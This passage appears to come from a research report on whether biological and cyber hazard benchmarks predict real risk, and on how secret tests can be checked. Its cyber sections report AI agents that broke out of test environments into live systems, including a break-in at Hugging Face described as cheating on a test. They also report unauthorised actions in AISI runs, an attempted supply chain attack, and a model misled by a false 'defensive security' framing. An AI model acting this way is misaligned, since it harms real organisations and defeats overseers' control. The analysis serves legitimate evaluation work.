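Even a benchmark that accurately predicted success in harmless laboratory work would not measure how likely an attack is. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into a complete project. They warn against concluding that a participant who succeeded could set up a laboratory or carry out such a project alone. An attacker would also have to intend harm, avoid detection, and complete steps that no harmless trial includes.

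Researchers can only estimate this last step by judgement. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold gain from models, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Their forecasts of biological risk came closer together once they knew the trial's results and one another's estimates, but agreement doesn't show they are right.

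A simple calculation shows how a fivefold gain could lead to only a twofold increase in risk. Suppose a share s of the risk comes from people whom models help as much as they help the trial's novices, and the rest of the risk doesn't change. The total risk is then multiplied by

(1 − s) + 5s = 1 + 4s

which equals 2 if s is 0.25. If such people accounted for only 5% of the risk, the same gain would raise the total by 20%. Laboratory trials can measure the fivefold gain but not s, which depends on who wants to carry out an attack and what prevents them now.

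Novices may also be the wrong people to study. SecureBio expects that the first people to misuse AI in this way will probably be those who could almost have succeeded without it, rather than complete novices. A small gain for them could matter more than a large one for beginners. Trials with trained biologists would better represent this group, but they would need harder tasks, because trained biologists could complete many of the novices' tasks unaided. The harder tasks would also raise more safety concerns, since they would be closer to the work an attacker needs to do.

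## Testing predictions in cyber security, where some outcomes can be observed

Researchers can test cyber predictions more directly than biological ones. A copy of a program has the same flaws as the original, so an agent that breaks into the copy has done much of what an attacker would do. A computer can check whether the break-in worked, and evaluators can run a whole attack on a simulated network without harming anyone. Researchers can also compare predictions with real intrusions by AI agents, though this is a rougher check.

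### A ladder of cyber tests

Cyber tests form a rough ladder, from knowledge questions up to capture-the-flag tasks and then to tests built from vulnerabilities (security flaws) in real software. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 projects. An AI agent receives the unrepaired code and a short description of the flaw, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw.

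A program then runs that input on the versions of the software from before and after the repair. The agent succeeds only if the old version crashes and the repaired one doesn't, so it gets no credit for an unrelated crash. This avoids lenient or inconsistent grading.

Cyber ranges are at the top.

| Type of test | Example | What counts as success | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | WMDP, 1,987 cyber questions | The answer matches the key | Any action on a computer |
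| Capture-the-flag tasks | Cybench, 40 tasks | The agent returns the hidden text | Long attacks that need many skills |
| Known vulnerabilities | CyberGym, 1,507 cases | The old version crashes and the repaired one doesn't | Moving through a network |
| Cyber ranges | AISI's The Last Ones, 32 steps | The agent completes steps of the attack | Usually, defenders who respond |

Agents in the CyberGym study also found 34 previously unreported vulnerabilities outside the benchmark. Researchers can count such discoveries without causing harm, because they can report them to the software's maintainers. If several models searched the same projects, researchers could check whether the models with higher CyberGym scores found more new vulnerabilities. This would be ordinary criterion validation, but only for finding vulnerabilities, which is one part of an attack.

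### Predicting range results from simpler tests

If these tests measure related capabilities, a model that does well on tests of individual cyber skills should complete more steps on a cyber range. Scores on knowledge questions should predict range results less well, because an agent also has to act on what it knows and recover from mistakes.

Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, found that models succeeded on about 70% of knowledge questions but only 20 to 40% of exercises that required attacking and defending at the same time. They conclude that knowledge doesn't imply the ability to attack or defend. The difference in averages can't establish this by itself, since the exercises might be harder. A better test of the prediction is whether models that score higher on the knowledge questions also do better in the exercises.

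AISI tests models on separate skills and on a cyber range, so the two sets of results can be compared. The range, called The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

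The models that led on separate tasks also did best on the range. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives pass rates on AISI's expert tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4. At that time, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were the only models that had completed the range.

The prediction was less accurate for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on separate tasks at all four levels of difficulty, but on the range it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on separate tasks but did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the range.

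Long attacks can magnify small differences in skill. Suppose an agent has the same chance q of completing each step, and one failure ends the attempt. It will complete an average of

q(1 − q³²) / (1 − q)

steps. With q at 95%, that is 15 steps, and the agent finishes the whole attack 19% of the time. With q at 98%, it averages 23 steps and finishes 52% of the time. Two models could therefore look nearly equal on separate tasks and very different on a range.

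A single difficult step can have the same effect. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether models stall because they lack a particular cyber skill or because they can't sustain a long plan. Evaluators could test this by restarting the agent just after the step that stopped it. If it then made good progress, the problem was probably that step. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence than the separate tasks because it has far fewer ranges than tasks.

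A range's name can be misleading too. AISI's Cooling Tower range represents an attack on industrial equipment, but Mythos Preview at first got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came before the equipment. Its failure was therefore weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

### Defenders and the harder range

The Last Ones has no active defenders and does not penalize an agent for setting off a security alert. In March 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) observed that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). So an agent that finishes the range might be caught early on a monitored network.

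*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) added some of this pressure. The public benchmark includes eight simulated company networks, some with decoy machines and software that blocks attacks. GPT-5.5 did best, completing 31.7% of the tasks inside these networks, or 46.3% with more specific hints. The agents sometimes got past the defences, but they also attacked decoys and left warning signs that defenders could have noticed.

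AISI built a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* announced that two had done so. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed attempts. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

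Other tests had already ranked GPT-6 Astra above GPT-5.6 Sol. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports average success rates on full attack scenarios of 27% for Sol and 59% for Astra. OpenAI had rated Sol below its "Critical" threshold but could not rule out that Astra had reached it. A model can reach that threshold by carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal, which is close to what Zero Energy required.

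These results only modestly support the lower tests, since anyone could have guessed that a company's newer model would beat its older one. Predicting how well Astra would do was harder, and AISI got it wrong. Irregular also seems to have mispredicted difficulty in its FrontierCyber tests of real software and hardware. Sol solved 14% of the "Easy" challenges, 15% of the "Medium" ones and 17% of the "Hard" ones, and Astra also did better on "Hard" than on "Medium". Unless these differences are due to chance, the labels don't describe what is difficult for these models.

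Zero Energy also had limits. An error in the simulated network gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, although they still had no login details. The range had automatic protection on its machines but no security team, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The lack of a security team makes it easier to attack than some real targets. The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports.

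### Intrusions outside simulation

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American consultancy Booz Allen, describes the campaign as conducted almost entirely by AI. The human operators built software around a commercial coding agent and got the model to do the work by falsely describing it as defensive security.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) describes the attack as an attempt to cheat on the test. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had reached real organisations' systems. The instructions for those tests described an offline simulation, but the environment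 was connected to the internet. Siddik treats the companies' accounts as preliminary because nobody has independently corroborated them.

AISI had its own incident that month, which it reported a week later. Its agents attempted one cyber challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In October, AISI published a follow-up on why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a software supply chain attack.

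Criminals have also used AI agents more since September 2026. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* says the NCSC has recorded several incidents in which attackers using autonomous security-testing tools broke into organisations and disrupted their work. In December, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) listed the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department among recent targets of AI-assisted attacks.

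### What the incidents can establish

If the accounts of these events are right, AI agents have broken into live systems, not just exercises designed for them to attack. A single well-documented case is enough to show that agents can do this, but it can't show how often they succeed.

To estimate a success rate, researchers need to know how many attempts failed. Suppose criminals use model A in 1,000 attacks, of which 20 succeed, and model B in 100 attacks, of which 10 succeed. A list of only the successful attacks makes A look twice as dangerous because criminals used it more often, but an attack with B is five times as likely to succeed.

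AISI's figure of 10 in 122 is the exception, because it includes the runs in which nothing happened. The rate is 8.2%, with a 95% interval from about 4.5% to 14.4%. But it measures how often agents acted without permission in one challenge, not how often they could break into a system when asked. It also combines runs from several models, so it isn't the rate for any one of them.

Disclosure is uneven too. The companies that reported incidents in their own tests had logs to search and decided to publish what they found. An attacker who runs an open model on private computers leaves the developer no logs, and the victim may not notice the attack or may not report it. A developer that investigates thoroughly can therefore appear to have the most dangerous models.

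It can also be hard to tell who carried out an attack and how much AI contributed. For example, Booz Allen says only that suspected Chinese actors "reportedly" used autonomous tools against government organisations in an Asian country in August. Speed is a possible sign of an AI agent, but attackers used fast automated programs long before language models.

For these reasons, researchers can't use the incidents to calculate how much an extra point on a benchmark adds to the risk, but they can use them to check whether the benchmarks test the right skills. The NCSC says recent attackers have relied on weak passwords and other long-standing problems, not on new memory errors. CyberGym consists entirely of memory errors, mostly in programs written in C and C++. It may be a good test of finding and triggering serious flaws, but it leaves out much of what attackers used in these incidents.

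### Whether earlier scores forecast the incidents

AISI gave some warning of the July intrusions, in which agents from two leading developers entered real systems. In April it had concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access.

But evaluators could not have used scores on The Last Ones to predict that agents would leave their test environments, because that depended on how well the developers had isolated the agents and on whether the agents would act outside their instructions. AISI had released a more relevant benchmark in March, SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out of an isolated environment. However, a benchmark counts as having forecast an incident only if evaluators named that benchmark as a predictor before the incident happened.

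The espionage campaign would have been harder to foresee from tests of agents working alone. AISI later estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released several weeks before reporting the campaign, could complete 80% of cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. That estimate used a small computing budget and a simple agent, whereas the attackers could divide the work into smaller tasks and build better software around the model. A low score for an unaided agent is therefore weak evidence that skilled people can't use the same model in a much longer attack. The Zero Energy test did not measure help to human attackers either.

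The attacks since September are another reason not to treat a low score on a cyber range as reassuring. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, the attackers combined ready-made agent software with cheap open models or with illicit access to other models. They used common tools and no new vulnerabilities, and gained mainly speed and persistence. An agent that stalls a third of the way through The Last Ones might still help someone try weak passwords on thousands of organisations.

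### Records for a real criterion study

A criterion study would need a record of every attempted attack, including the failures. Each entry should identify the model and version, the software around it, the computing budget and any safeguards, as well as the target's defences and how much human help the model had. If investigators also recorded how far each attack got, they could compare that with the number of steps the same model completes on a cyber range.

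National incident statistics provide only part of the evidence needed to test these predictions. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in the year to August 2026, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. These figures omit unreported attacks, and they can't be matched to benchmark scores unless investigators identify the AI model used in each attack.

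Authorised penetration tests, in which an organisation pays people to attack its systems, would be a better source. The testers know about every attempt, and they can stop before causing damage. Researchers could randomly assign a model to each organisation that agrees to take part and have a human team watch. AISI has said it will track how AI-assisted penetration tests perform on real systems.

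Suppose one model scores 40% on a cyber benchmark and reaches its goal in 6 of 60 penetration tests, while another scores 60% and succeeds in 15 of 60. The success rate rises by 15 percentage points, or 0.75 points for each additional point on the benchmark. The 95% interval for that slope runs from about 0.1 to 1.4, so 120 tests would give only a rough estimate. With only two models, researchers also couldn't tell whether the benchmark score or some other difference between the models explains the result. They would need more models, including some with similar general capability but different cyber scores.

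Such a study would measure how likely an attempt is to succeed against organisations that volunteer, which may have better security than most. It would not measure how many criminals try. Developers could supply some of that information from records of misuse on their services, if they reported failed attempts as well as successful ones and let an outside body check the counts. For open models, investigators would have to rely mostly on what victims notice and report.

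## Carrying out the checks when tests and models are secret

The most realistic questions for a hazard benchmark are also the ones that would help an attacker most. Designers therefore publish less of a test the closer it comes to a real attack, so fewer people can check it. SecureBio acknowledges that a benchmark aimed closely at one threat may have to stay fully private and go without outside scrutiny.

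O'Brien and colleagues could find 405 shortcut questions in WMDP's biology section because Li and colleagues had published the questions. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 included 33 private questions on biological weapons from the consultancy Deloitte. Those questions come closer to the hazard than WMDP's do, but outsiders can't check them for similar flaws.

### Who can run which checks

A full validation requires the questions and answer key, the unreleased model, a version of it without refusal training, the logs, and the scores of many other models, and usually nobody has all of these.

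| Party | Usually has | Can check alone | Still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test designer | Questions, answer key, experts' scores | Coverage, shortcuts, scores of released models | Unreleased models, versions without refusal training |
| AI developer | Its own unreleased models, versions without refusal training, logs | Refusals, cheating, the effect of computing budgets | Other companies' models and private tests |
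| Government institute or other outside evaluator | Its own private tests, temporary access to some models | Cheating in its own logs, differences between companies' models | More time, and sometimes the version without refusal training |
| Independent researcher | Public questions, released models, published scores | Coverage and shortcuts in public tests | Private questions and logs |

The developer can run the most checks on its own model, but it also has the most to gain from a low score. Ho and Berg point out that companies have an incentive to test too little or to under-report, since a high score means extra safeguards and delay. Ho and Berg would trust outside evaluators more, but these evaluators often can't test the newest models before release.

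If an outside evaluator tests a model on the developer's computers, the evaluator has to send the questions there, and the developer could keep a copy. If the developer gives the evaluator the model instead, someone could steal it.

### What developers disclose

In their June 2025 review of eight companies, Ho and Berg found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models for biological risk. Anthropic described ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI described four for o3 and o4-mini. Only Anthropic gave danger thresholds for individual tests. Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy is justified, but they doubt that this explains every omission, because companies also leave out harmless details such as the range of possible scores.

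Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three of the most detailed model reports from spring 2025 with the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)*. For most of the tests, two of the three researchers judged separately whether the developer had met each criterion, then settled disagreements with the third. They also invited the companies to object. The best-documented test in the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, and the best-documented test in the Claude Opus 4 report met 11 of 23. No test in Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro report met more than 5 of 19.

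For the Virology Capabilities Test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while the other two companies gave human scores but no confidence intervals. None of the three printed a sample question for any test, stated concretely what results would have changed its conclusion, or fully described its elicitation (the prompts, tools and computing budget used to bring out a model's best performance).

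A missing detail about format can change how a result looks. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test when they had to choose one correct answer. On the harder version that SecureBio recommends, in which the model has to pick out every correct statement, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A score of 59% is far from perfect, which casts doubt on Reed and colleagues' suggestion that the easier version may have reached its ceiling. Chance could also have hidden the difference, and OpenAI used an early edition with slightly different questions.

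OpenAI documented its use of ProtocolQA, the test with 11 of 20 criteria, fairly well. In the o3 report, OpenAI clearly explains that it replaced multiple-choice questions with free-text ones to make the test harder and more realistic. For a later model, gpt-oss, it also gave the number of questions and the scientists' median score, which is enough to calculate a rough margin of error and compare the model with people.

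Anthropic describes the 33 questions on biological weapons as covering "specific steps of the weaponization pathway", but Reed and colleagues couldn't tell whether a model had to recall facts or make a plan, or how detailed its answers had to be. One sample question with the sensitive words removed would have made much of this clear.

These reports are from 2025, and Reed and colleagues have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time. For example, Reflection's 2026 report on Beam gives expert scores for four of the six biology tests discussed earlier, but not for the two agentic ones.

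*STREAM* does not yet cover cyber tests, but evaluators can often disclose more about them. AISI's results for The Last Ones include the number of attempts and successes and the average number of steps completed, so readers can calculate their own intervals. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that Anthropic reported flexible limits on computing in its cyber tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

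### Letting outsiders check without publishing the questions

*STREAM* lets a developer leave sensitive details out of its public report if it shows them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and that party publishes a statement about what it saw. Reed and colleagues recommend the same for elicitation methods, which companies may keep secret because they could help attackers or competitors. The statement is most useful if it is specific. Readers learn very little from "we reviewed the evaluation." If the reviewers instead write "we read all the questions and repeated the test without refusal training," readers no longer have to trust the developer on those two points.

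Auditors can check one model well, but studying how tests relate to one another requires scores from many models. Developers could pool these scores in a shared table, with a row for each model and a column for each question. Each column would be labeled with a code number instead of the question's text, and a second code would identify questions from the same source. Researchers could then calculate reliability, the effect of shared sources and paired differences between models without seeing the questions.

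Sharing even a table of total scores would help. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.60 across one developer's four models. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.85 to 0.99, so the result is almost useless. If five developers pooled scores for four models each and found the same correlation, the interval would run from 0.21 to 0.82. The true interval would be somewhat wider, because models from the same developer are related.

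Designers can also publish part of a test and hold the rest back. SecureBio considers both private held-out questions and canary strings important for catching models that have memorised the answers. Canary strings are unique pieces of text that show whether a file has ended up in training data. Li and colleagues' 122 unpublished questions let them check WMDP in a similar way. But each test on a developer's computers might expose the held-out questions, so they become less reliable with repeated use. An evaluator with 200 held-out questions could use a fresh set of 50 for each of four releases, but the margin of error would be twice as large as with all 200.

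In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to having them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside a company could run their own questions on an unreleased model and read the logs there, which would reduce the need for them to hand over their tests or for the company to hand over its model. How much they could validate would depend on whether they get the version without refusal training, enough time, and the right to publish results the company dislikes.

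### What the European Union's code requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to comply with part of the EU's AI Act. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the FAR.AI website, names Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories. They promise evaluations with three qualities:

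- Internal validity means that results are as accurate as possible in the test setting and free of flaws in method that could undermine them. Developers can show this with large enough samples, repeated runs, inspection of logs and agreement between graders.
- External validity means that results are well enough calibrated to stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test. Developers may show this by documenting the test environment and how it differs from the real world.
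- Reproducibility means that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. For a secret test, a developer can give these securely to the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising such models.

The first definition covers many of the checks on precision, shortcuts and cheating. A developer could meet the second by accurately describing how a written test differs from a laboratory, without showing that the test's scores predict anything in the laboratory. None of the three definitions mentions agreement between tests of the same hazard, or separating a hazard from general capability.

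The Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* reproduce the detailed requirements. Evaluators should get suitable access, which can include the model version with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which can be more time than developers have before a release. Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless they can't find any or the new model is similarly safe to one already assessed. Signatories may not store or analyse an outside evaluator's questions and answers without permission, which formally addresses the copying problem.

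The exception for similarly safe models depends partly on benchmarks. On tests of general capability and of the specific risk, the new model must score no higher than the older one, or only negligibly higher. If the hazard test is poor, a developer could skip outside evaluation of a model that is more dangerous than its scores suggest. The code does require a safety margin for measurement error, and there must be no other reason to expect a higher risk.

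Developers send the AI Office a report with their results, scoring methods, elicitation and any human baselines, plus at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five is a small number. If 10% of a test's questions are flawed, the chance that five random samples include at least one of them is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

The AI Office can ask for more samples, and with 30 the chance rises to 96%. Developers also have to update the report if something materially undermines the external validity of their evaluations. A laboratory trial in which a benchmark failed to predict novices' success could count.

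The public can't easily tell how well companies have reported against these rules. The AI Office receives the report with only the redactions that national security law requires. The public gets a summary where one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and the company may remove sensitive details from it. Outsiders have therefore compared the rules with what companies publish voluntarily. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) made this comparison for eight companies' main models. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* compared a draft of the code with what more than a dozen companies had published, with the caution that the comparison does not indicate legal compliance.

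According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026, and a year later for models released before August 2025. Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management elsewhere was still voluntary in early 2026.

### What the checks cost

SecureBio estimates that developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while an uplift study large enough to give a clear answer costs millions. The ranges can overlap, since METR's cost estimate for LAB-Bench is higher than the cost of the 2025 laboratory trial.

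The larger difference is in reuse. Suppose a benchmark costs $300,000 to develop and $10,000 to run on each model. If it stays useful for 12 models, it costs $35,000 per model. If it becomes too easy after three, it costs $110,000 per model, still far less than a $2 million trial.

Secrecy wastes some of this advantage. If five developers each spend $300,000 on a private test, they spend $1.5 million on five sets of scores that nobody can compare. One outside evaluator could run a single test on all their models for much less, or build several tests in different formats for the same money. Many of the checks are cheap once a test exists. Showing a model only the answer options costs about as much as one more ordinary run. Having outside experts rate the questions takes their time, but nobody has to write new questions.

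### A validation record without the questions

A developer could publish the results of these checks on one page. The record below is for an invented test and model. It describes the steps of an attack only in broad terms, because a detailed list could itself be sensitive. It also lists what the test leaves out, which is uncommon. Only 34% of the safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed explicitly state their blind spots, such as possible data contamination.

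Readers could use such a record to redo parts of the analysis. The usual correction for guessing, which assumes a chance score of 25%, gives an estimate that this model can answer 36% of the questions without guessing. But the model scored 33% when shown only the answer options, and using that figure instead of 25% lowers the estimate to 28%. The confidence interval for the score is about 10% wider than the simple formula gives, because each writer supplied six questions and the record lists an assumed correlation of 0.04 between questions by the same writer.

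| Item | Published entry | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A low score rules out expert-level help for novices in finding out why a virology experiment failed | Developer |
| Decision rule | Ruled out only if the upper end of the interval is below 40% | Institute, which received the rule before testing |
| Questions | 240 with four options each, by 40 writers; one sample attached with the organism's name removed | Institute, which read all 240 |
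| Coverage | 190 on finding faults, 50 on interpreting measurements; 202 relevant to the claim (84%) | Three outside virologists |
| Left out | Obtaining materials, manual skill, persistence after failure, follow-up questions | Three outside virologists |
| Answer key | Two experts who wrote no questions agreed with 229 answers (95%) | Test designer |
| Human scores | 18 virologists with internet access, 36%; 20 science undergraduates with internet access, 28% | Test designer |
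| Test conditions | Final model version, written reasoning allowed, no tools, one run | Institute, from the logs |
| Score | 125 of 240 (52%), 95% interval 45% to 59% | Institute, which marked the answers again |
| Options alone | 33%, against 25% by chance | Institute |
| Refusals | 3% of questions; the version without refusal training scored 54% | Institute, which ran both versions |
| New questions | 30 of 60 correct (50%) | Institute, which wrote them |
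| Reliability | 0.81 across 14 models from five developers | Researchers with the shared score table |
| Agreement with another protocol test | 0.74 across the same models, 95% interval 0.34 to 0.91 | Researchers with the shared score table |
| Correlation with general capability | 0.70 across the same models, 95% interval 0.27 to 0.90 | Researchers with the shared score table |
| Prediction of novices' laboratory results | Not tested | – |
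| Conclusion | Capability not ruled out; safeguards added | Developer |
| Reasons to revise the record | A model scores above 85%, the questions leak, or a laboratory trial contradicts the claim | Developer and institute |
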